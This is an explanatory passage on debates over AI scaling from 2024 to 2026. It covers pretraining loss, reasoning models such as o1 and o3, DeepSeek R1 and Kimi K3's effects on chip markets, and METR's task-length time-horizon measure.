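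Amodei gave a fuller answer on Lex Fridman's podcast. He said that scaling laws are observed regularities, and that he would bet on their continuing but wasn't certain of it. He acknowledged that developers could run out of data, but he was optimistic mainly because he had seen people wrongly predict the end of scaling many times. Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars that month. Platformer still gave him some credit, on the grounds that many people at Anthropic worry about fast progress and would be relieved to announce a slowdown. That seems generous given the funding round, though Amodei did acknowledge that a data shortage could prove him wrong.

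Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, discussed the question at the company's Ignite conference on 19 November. He too compared scaling laws to Moore's law, and he welcomed the debate because it might lead to new ideas. He also pointed to a new scaling law, in which a model improves by using more compute when it answers. This view suited Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest backer and was spending heavily on data centres, because models that reason for longer also require chips.

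The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was the most pessimistic of the four. On a podcast that month, he said that developers were adding chips at the same rate as before without getting the same improvement in intelligence, and that the leading models seemed to be reaching the same ceiling. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owned shares in AI laboratories, which would suffer if he was right. But it also owned shares in many startups that rent models, which could then choose the cheapest of several equally good suppliers.

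Amodei and Nadella had both conceded that pretraining might stop paying. The question that divided people was whether anything could take its place.

### o1 and o3

Two months before the stories appeared, OpenAI had begun selling a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model and a possible new source of gains. Jerry Tworek, who led the work on o1, explained in Fast Company's *How OpenAI’s Jerry Tworek found a new way forward* that the model tries one approach to a problem and, if that leads nowhere, goes back and tries another. He thought that developers could scale several things, of which the pretraining run was only one.

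OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. It also published a chart showing that o1's score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to answer. The chart's compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute. OpenAI left the absolute amounts off the axis, so outsiders could not tell how much compute the next gain would take.

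Noam Brown, another of o1's developers, often used poker to illustrate the idea. He said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this result gives little reason to expect the same gain in legal advice. Competition mathematics and much of programming are more like poker, because a program can check the answer and reward the model for getting it right.

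The stronger evidence came on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. It had tested the model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. *Thoughts on OpenAI o3* (2024) points out that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public puzzles. The scores come from a separate set kept out of the training data, so o3 could not have memorised the answers, although it had practised the format.

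Using 172 times as much compute with the new method raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, which roughly halved the share of failures, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Many people can solve one of these puzzles in a few minutes, but ARC Prize first estimated that the larger runs had cost about $3,000 a puzzle and later thought the figure might be nearer $30,000.

OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, but did not say how much compute this took. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI tested the version of o3 released in April 2025 and measured about 10%, still several times the previous best. The two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI had probably let its version reason for much longer. The released version also scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the grid puzzles, so the new method had not produced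 general skill at unfamiliar problems.

Six weeks after the news stories, there was good evidence that models' test scores could rise quickly without a larger pretraining run. The evidence was strongest in mathematics and programming, and the best scores were too expensive to achieve in a commercial product.

### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

On 12 February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, its last model without built-in reasoning. Gary Marcus replied the same day in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* (Marcus, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI had every reason to launch a GPT-5, so giving its largest model a lesser name meant that the model had failed to meet the expectations raised by scaling laws. He took this as the end of the idea that one can predict a system's performance from its size and data.

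After OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee described it as GPT-5 under another name in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that* (Lee, 2025). He saw the model as a demonstration of both the power and the limits of pretrained models.

OpenAI's launch figures bear out both halves of Lee's description. They compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

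| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Price per million input tokens | $2.50 | $75 | $1.10 |

GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o on every test in the table, and it scored four times as high on the mathematics competition. But o3-mini did better still, at less than a fiftieth of the price per token. Reasoning models write many more tokens for each answer, which narrows the price gap but doesn't close it. A larger pretraining run still improved the model, but it had become a very expensive way to improve mathematics and code, the abilities developers were most eager to sell.

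Marcus was right that Orion had disappointed OpenAI and that the company would now put its effort into reasoning. However, a scaling law predicts loss, and no one outside the company knew Orion's loss, so a modest product name can't show that the law had failed.

OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus and moved on to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Google recovered sooner, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, ranked first on Epoch AI's index. The unnamed staff had described their companies' unfinished models accurately or nearly so, but readers who took the stories to mean that AI was about to stall were proved wrong within months.

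### OpenAI publishes its loss figures

For two years, nobody outside OpenAI could check what had happened to its base models, the models produced by pretraining. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay on OpenAI's website. He was proposing that laboratories use this measure to limit development, but the figures are also relevant to the dispute of 2024.

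The figures are log-perplexities, another name for loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki gives four levels and a forecast. The table below converts them to perplexity, assuming they are in nats, the usual unit. The last column shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

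| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | above 45% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

These perplexities are far lower than a model's perplexity on ordinary web pages, because code is repetitive and follows strict rules. At the level where Pachocki expects more new abilities, a model would be about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

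The improvement from 2.5 to 2.1 adds up over a passage, even though it looks small for three years and many billions of dollars. A difference of 0.15 nats per token comes to 15 nats over 100 tokens, so the better model gives a typical 100-token stretch of code a probability about three million times higher. To do that, it has to correctly predict more of the details that depend on the rest of the program, such as which function the programmer will call next.

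The improvement is also larger if one counts only the loss above the floor. Nobody knows where the floor lies for OpenAI's code, but if it were 0.5, the loss above it would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.26, a cut of more than a third, while the total fell by only a sixth. Pachocki argues from this that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence. The arithmetic supports the smaller gains, but the larger leaps are a conjecture, since no formula connects loss with intelligence. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the chart came out, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

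OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onward. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he also puts GPT-4.5 close to GPT-5.5. He dates the new improvement from GPT-5.3, with a very large fall in perplexity between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further fall to the internal model.

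The fitted line is consistent with his view. It rises by 0.022 a year, or about 0.08 over three and a half years. GPT-4 had already gained that much over GPT-3.5 by March 2023, so the later models, apart from GPT-4.5, added little.

### Whether pretraining stood still

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Scores on Epoch AI's index support him. The best reasoning models rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, a gain of more than 13 points in 11 months. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. Reasoning does not change pretraining loss, so OpenAI's chart could stay flat while these scores rose.

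OpenAI did make a better base model in those years, GPT-4.5, which predicted the company's code better than GPT-4 did. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as confirmation that pretraining never hit a plateau, contrary to the stories of 2024. He and Mowshowitz do not really disagree about the data. Raschka is asking whether a bigger run still lowers the loss, which it did for GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz is asking whether the models that most people used had better pretraining than GPT-4, and until GPT-5.3 they mostly did not.

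OpenAI seems to have used its advances in the meantime partly to make its models cheaper to run. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when it came out, and GPT-5.2 cost $1.75. Cheaper chips and stronger competition explain some of that drop, but a company can also use better pretraining methods to reach the same loss with a smaller model, which is cheaper to run and easier to train for reasoning. The chart doesn't show this progress, because the loss stays level while the cost falls sharply. A very large model also has to be spread over many chips that exchange data quickly, and OpenAI did not have enough machines of that kind to offer a model like GPT-4.5 to hundreds of millions of people.

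The "other means" also depended on pretraining. Pachocki says that GPT-4's base model was already good at reasoning in steps, and that this is why OpenAI later trained models specifically for it. The reinforcement learning of 2024 and 2025 built on an ability the model had gained from pretraining in 2022, so defenders of scaling can fairly claim some of the credit for o1.

The evidence suggests that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's main products barely changed, partly by choice, while the models' abilities improved through reasoning. Reuters summed up Sutskever's view with the word "plateaued", which describes the loss well enough for about three years but proved wrong as a forecast in 2026.

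### Doubts about the curve

All this depends on one chart, and there are several reasons to be careful with it. The test text is OpenAI's own code. Coding agents became the laboratories' most profitable product in 2026, so they had a strong reason to put more code into their pretraining data. That would lower the loss on code faster than on history or medicine. Pachocki accepts that the choice of text matters, and says that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. He chose it because it is the measure OpenAI relies on most.

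The held-out sample is also small, as Mowshowitz notes. This matters less for comparing models, since every model was tested on the same text and an unusually hard file would worsen all their results. It matters more for small differences, such as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, than for the drop in 2026.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is a more awkward problem. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same file contains fewer tokens, and each is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for a piece of code, a model that scores 0.91 per new token would score about 0.86 per old token. In that case, a chart that did not correct for the change would hide an improvement more than half as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It is unclear whether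 OpenAI made the correction. If it did not, pretraining improved more during the flat stretch than the chart suggests. The change could not have caused the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written at length on the economics of scaling, goes further and suspects that the graph's whole shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but cannot rule it out. One argument against Ord's suspicion is that the steep part of the curve coincides with large gains that people measured in other ways, including the mathematics results of 2026. The flat part has weaker outside support, because reasoning raised test scores throughout those years and would have hidden whatever pretraining contributed.

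The chart also describes a single company. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a curve for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). It also falls over time. This second curve adds evidence, but it can't show whether the flat years at OpenAI were typical of the industry or resulted from OpenAI's own decisions about which models to build.

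### The Stanford panel of November 2026

Twelve days before OpenAI published its figures, a panel of twelve experts repeated the main argument of 2024. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks such a panel to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired this one. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel found that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running short of new, high-quality data, and that the compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

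The shortage of data concerns the first of the four claims, that training loss keeps falling. According to OpenAI's figures, loss fell faster in 2026 than at any time since at least 2022, which is evidence against the panel's view. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute. If researchers found ways for models to learn more from the same text, the panel could be right that new data is scarce but wrong about the effect on training loss.

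The panel contradicted the fourth claim, arguing that the spending does not earn a return. It found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, but that the economic benefit did not yet show up in national statistics or companies' returns. "AI is not yet paying its way," the panel wrote. A fall in a model's loss, or prediction error, does not show that the spending earns a return.

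The panel's argument can hold even if measured abilities are still rising. The AI Index, the other regular survey of the field run by Stanford HAI, reported the same year that capabilities were "advancing quickly" (Stanford HAI, 2026). An investor could accept both findings and still decline to fund the next training run. OpenAI's essay reports how far its models' loss fell in 2026 but not what the improvement cost, so an outsider can't work out whether it was worth the money.

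## January 2025: the fall in chip shares after DeepSeek's R1

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost more market value than any company ever had in a day. A week earlier, the Chinese startup DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to match OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's results in December had suggested that models could keep improving, but investors now wondered whether this would take as many chips as they had assumed.

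### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released V3, a competitor to GPT-4o, in late December 2024, then trained it further to make R1. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the parameters and run the models on their own machines. DeepSeek did not release the training data (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025).

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a great deal of compute because the amount of computation depends on how many parameters are used. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company also trained V3 with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and are faster to process than longer ones.

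To teach V3 to reason, DeepSeek had it write 16 answers to each question and used a program to check them. Each answer's score depended on how it compared with the other 15. If four of the 16 were right, each right answer scored about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reports that this raised an experimental version's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any human-written solutions to copy.

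| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports. R1 did less well on other tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), put R1 about 12 points behind the best closed models on a combined score out of 100. The claim that R1 matched o1 was fair for mathematics and programming, but R1 did worse on factual questions.

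### What the $5.6 million left out

V3's training cost of $5.576 million alarmed investors. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the hours against standard scaling formulas, which gave about 2.5 million, so DeepSeek's count is believable.

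DeepSeek said explicitly that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excluded the purchase of any chips and the extra training for R1, which cost $294,000 at the same rental rate. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that the company had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, and concluded that its total spending was not vastly different from an American laboratory's. At about $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 chips in V3's training cluster alone would have cost about $41 million to buy.

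Journalists compared the $5.6 million with the $100 million OpenAI had spent training GPT-4 (for example, Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*). But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than two years before DeepSeek trained V3, and the cost of reaching a given ability had been falling since.

### The fall on 27 January

V3's training cost had been public for a month, and the market had hardly reacted. Then, in late January, DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's store. The app also showed users the model's reasoning, while OpenAI hid that of its own models, and Amodei suspects this explains much of the attention. Over the weekend, people in Silicon Valley passed around a nearly 12,000-word blog post by Jeffrey Emanuel, who had worked in investment and software.

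On Monday Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* puts the loss in market value at $593 billion, more than twice the previous record, which Nvidia had also set, the previous September. Shares in the chipmaker Broadcom also fell 17%. Microsoft, which buys chips in huge quantities, fell only 2%.

### Would cheaper AI need fewer chips?

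*The Short Case for Nvidia Stock* (Emanuel, 2025) gave the clearest account of the sellers' reasoning. It argued that DeepSeek had reached similar ability with far less compute and had published its methods, so every other laboratory would copy them. Total demand for compute "should be divided by some big number", which Emanuel thought might be 25 or 30. Investors had bought Nvidia's shares expecting enormous chip sales, and those sales would now be smaller.

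His number was probably too high. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released five months earlier. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, and on better chips. It also uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, so most of the saving may have come from V3's mixture of experts. Emanuel had other reasons to bet against Nvidia. He pointed out that its largest customers were all designing their own chips, which would threaten its profit margins even without DeepSeek.

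Microsoft's Satya Nadella responded to the sell-off with a post that began "Jevons paradox strikes again!" In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after Watt's steam engine made better use of it, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. Nadella expected AI use to grow in the same way as the technology became more efficient. Bank of America analysts agreed, writing in a note quoted by Fortune (2025) that smarter and cheaper models would speed up adoption by businesses.

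The sellers and Nadella disagreed about how much use would grow. Spending is price multiplied by use, so if the price falls by a factor of ten, spending falls only if use grows less than tenfold. After such a price cut, a company that had paid $1 million a year for AI would pay $300,000 if it used three times as much, and $3 million if it used 30 times as much. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) says the Jevons paradox holds only when buyers respond very strongly to price, and that it is questionable at best whether they would for AI.

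Chip sales have a different break-even point, because a price can fall for reasons other than efficiency. If the price of an answer falls tenfold but the compute behind it falls only fourfold, with the rest of the cut coming out of the seller's profit, use has to grow only fourfold to keep the chips as busy as before. If use grew fivefold, customers would spend half as much, but Nvidia's chips would do 25% more work.

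Amodei's reply, which didn't depend on customers, was that laboratories spend any saving on training a better model because more intelligence is worth so much to them. If a new technique halves the cost of a $100 million model, the laboratory still spends $100 million and gets a model that would previously have cost $200 million. This requires investors to keep funding the laboratories and the extra ability to be worth the money. The second condition is far from guaranteed, since under the 2020 scaling law a fourfold saving put back into pretraining lowers the loss by only about 7%. In January 2025 laboratories had a particularly good use for the money, because they had only begun to scale up reinforcement learning and small sums still brought large gains.

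### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei called Nvidia's fall "baffling" because he thought DeepSeek had done nothing unusual. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote his essay in late January 2025, so he expected an equally good model to cost a quarter to a third as much by then. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about another factor of two, so he considered it entirely normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as Sonnet. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $45 million, V3 cost what the trend predicted, and if it means $30 million, V3 cost a little more than the trend predicted.

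He ran a competing laboratory and campaigned for export controls on chips, so he had an interest in this conclusion, and the fourfold rate was his own guess. But the rate does explain the comparison that newspapers made. If costs fell fourfold a year, a model that cost $100 million in the summer of 2022 would have cost about $4 million in late 2024, and DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on a better one. The comparison with Llama fits his estimate less well, because an elevenfold saving in five months is much faster than fourfold a year, though it may mainly show that Meta had chosen an expensive design.

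Amodei's estimate is about training models, but customers pay to run them. Estimates vary widely on how fast the price of running a model falls for a fixed level of ability.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| a16z, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz | Price per token at fixed exam scores | About 10 times |
| Epoch AI | Price per token at fixed scores on six benchmarks | 9 to 900 times |
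| *The Price of Progress* (2025), from MIT FutureTech | Price of running a model at a fixed level of performance | 5 to 10 times |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the price per token. Epoch AI found that this price fell 40-fold for models matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions. But if a reasoning model writes eight times as many tokens, an answer becomes only five times cheaper. *The Price of Progress* cites another study that avoids this problem by measuring the cost of getting one correct answer. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on a set of ordinary mathematics problems and only about threefold a year on the harder AIME. The fastest declines Epoch AI found were the most recent, and it doubts that they will last.

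For customers, the lower estimates are the better guide, and they are consistent with Amodei's fourfold decline in training costs. But R1's price was lower than they imply. Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, noted that R1 cost 27 times less to use than o1, which OpenAI had first offered a little over four months earlier. In that time, the price would have fallen about fourfold at a rate of 40-fold a year, and only about elevenfold at 900-fold a year.

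So V3's training cost was roughly on the curve, as Amodei argued, while R1's price was well below it. Efficiency alone is unlikely to explain such a drop. OpenAI had been almost the only seller of a strong reasoning model and could charge a high price until a competitor arrived. The new competition was bad news for OpenAI's investors, but it gave no reason to expect lower demand for chips.

### The recovery

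Technology shares soon rose again as OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth many billions of dollars, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. By July 2026 Nvidia was the most valuable listed company in the world, and investors who had sold on 27 January because they expected chip demand to collapse had missed large gains.

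Amodei's reply explains the first year of the recovery better than Nadella's. If the Jevons paradox had applied, people should have found many new uses for the cheap model. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. That is surely an exaggeration, but the revenue did go to more expensive models. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion by August 2026, nearly all of it added since the general release of Claude Code in May 2025.

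Evidence for Nadella's version came later. In August 2026 Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues say this was twice the volume that went through OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. Some of those customers must have switched from more expensive models, so not all of that volume was new demand.

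### Kimi K3

Investors faced the same question again in July 2026, when the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights by the end of the month. Moonshot claimed that K3 competed with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost much less to run. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

An index of chip shares lost about 10% that week. That Friday, Nvidia fell only 1.2%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets*. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, fell 7% although it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 9%. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, estimated that K3 had taken $314 billion off the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. His estimate is a rough guess because neither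 company's shares traded publicly, but it shows that investors were now worried about the AI laboratories as well as the chipmakers.

Chip shares rose in China on the same news that had led American investors to sell chip shares. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, gained as much as 5.4% because traders expected competition between laboratories to increase spending on chips.

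K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3, which suggests that laboratories spend their savings on bigger models. Lango (2026) says in *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, an investment newsletter, that K3 ran into a shortage of chips after its launch, and takes this as a sign that cheap models increase demand. The shortage could equally reflect the American export controls, which limit how many advanced chips a Chinese company can buy.

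In September the fund manager Invesco described both episodes as "air pockets" and expected falling costs to keep raising demand for compute. Invesco sells investments, so it has a commercial reason to reassure investors. It also admitted that investors still know little about how much compute laboratories buy or how much each customer uses, and the argument of January 2025 can't be settled without those figures.

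### How far open-weight models trail

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each period of progress. For reasoning models, the delay was 8.5 months, from o1's preview in September 2024 to an updated R1 in May 2025. For coding agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the delay halves with each period, though three periods are too few to establish a trend.

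Mollick's estimate of six to twelve months is longer, but the two figures measure different things. A laboratory's model took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, but Anthropic had released better models by then. Developers can also train models for public benchmarks. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own selection of tests, yet the firm's staff preferred Fable for their daily work.

The delay limits how long a closed laboratory can charge a high price. Suppose it spends $1 billion training a model, which then earns $100 million a month after running costs until an open-weight equivalent removes the profit. The laboratory needs ten months to recover its money. With a lead of 8.5 months it loses $150 million, and with a lead of 4.8 months it loses $520 million, even if the model was the best in the world at release.

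Customers do not all leave at once. The delivery company DoorDash gives its hardest tasks to Anthropic's models and simpler ones to Moonshot's, so Anthropic keeps the work it can charge most for. A laboratory can also release a better model before the old one loses its value, and OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released one every 51 days on average. But each new model costs money to train, so investors who fund one lead over competitors will soon have to fund the next. Nvidia is less exposed, because customers who switch to an open-weight model still need chips to run it.

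## March 2025: METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete

Investors who bought chip shares again after the DeepSeek sell-off were betting that models would keep improving. On 19 March 2025, seven weeks after the sell-off, METR published a chart that gave them a new way to judge the pace of improvement. The chart shows the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR is a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models so that the public and policymakers can follow their progress.

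According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors studied METR's chart for signs that the boom was fading or speeding up, and OpenAI and Anthropic tried to beat each other's scores on it. METR accepts free computing credits from the large AI companies, but no money.

METR chose to measure task length because exam scores had become a poor guide to what models could do at work. In its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR pointed out that models still could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's. METR's view was that AI agents usually have the knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together. If so, a task's length should be a good predictor of whether a model will finish it.

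### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing share-trading strategies by a factor of 30.

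METR then timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR used its researchers' estimates for the 21 tasks that had no human times.

Next, each model tried each task about eight times inside a program that let it use tools. Another program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the pass mark at the level of a human expert.

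METR fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The values of h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

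METR plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A horizon of one hour refers to tasks that take people about an hour. The model may finish them in a few minutes, but METR ignores how long it takes. The figure applies only to this collection of tasks, so it does not mean that the model can do everything a person does in an hour.

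Kwa and colleagues also read the records of 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 failed twice for that reason. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight of GPT-4's. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, whose failures were on harder tasks, but it suggests that models improved partly by learning to change their approach after a mistake.

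### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR also calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that these horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so tasks must be much shorter to raise it from 50% to 80%. The two horizons determine the whole curve. For example, if a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms.

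| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 17 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

The top two rows only extend the formula. METR had too few tasks to measure horizons at 95% with any confidence.

Gary Marcus's main objection was about reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026, he called 50% a low bar and said that a graph that demands no more "does not address reliable performance". METR also measures the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success, which in the 2025 paper doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as at 50%. This indicates that the trend does not depend on the 50% threshold, though 80% is still too low for customers who need the work to be right.

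How much this matters depends on how easily someone can check the result. A programmer with good automated tests can run a model again when it fails. Four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 94% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. A lawyer who has to read every draft closely to find out whether it is wrong gains much less from trying again.

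### The choice of starting year

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a second version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1. It had 228 tasks, 31 of which took eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days. But when METR fitted lines to recent models alone, it found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

These rates give very different dates for when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work. The table shows each date, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025 and which had a horizon of 60 minutes.

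| Doubling time | Period of the models behind it | Growth in a year | One working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.4 times | May 2029 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 6.9 times | October 2027 |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 17 times | December 2026 |

Starting the trend in 2019 implies a wait more than two years longer than starting it in 2024. The 2019 start provides more data, but if developers changed how they train models in 2024, when they turned to reasoning, the record of GPT-2 and GPT-3 is a poor guide to what comes next. Starting in 2024 leaves only two years of models, so one or two unusual releases can easily change the trend, and the early gains from a new method may not last. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would explain.

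The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of improvement. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. With the new tasks, METR's estimates fell for older models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and rose for newer ones (by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5), which made the trend line steeper even though the models themselves had not changed.

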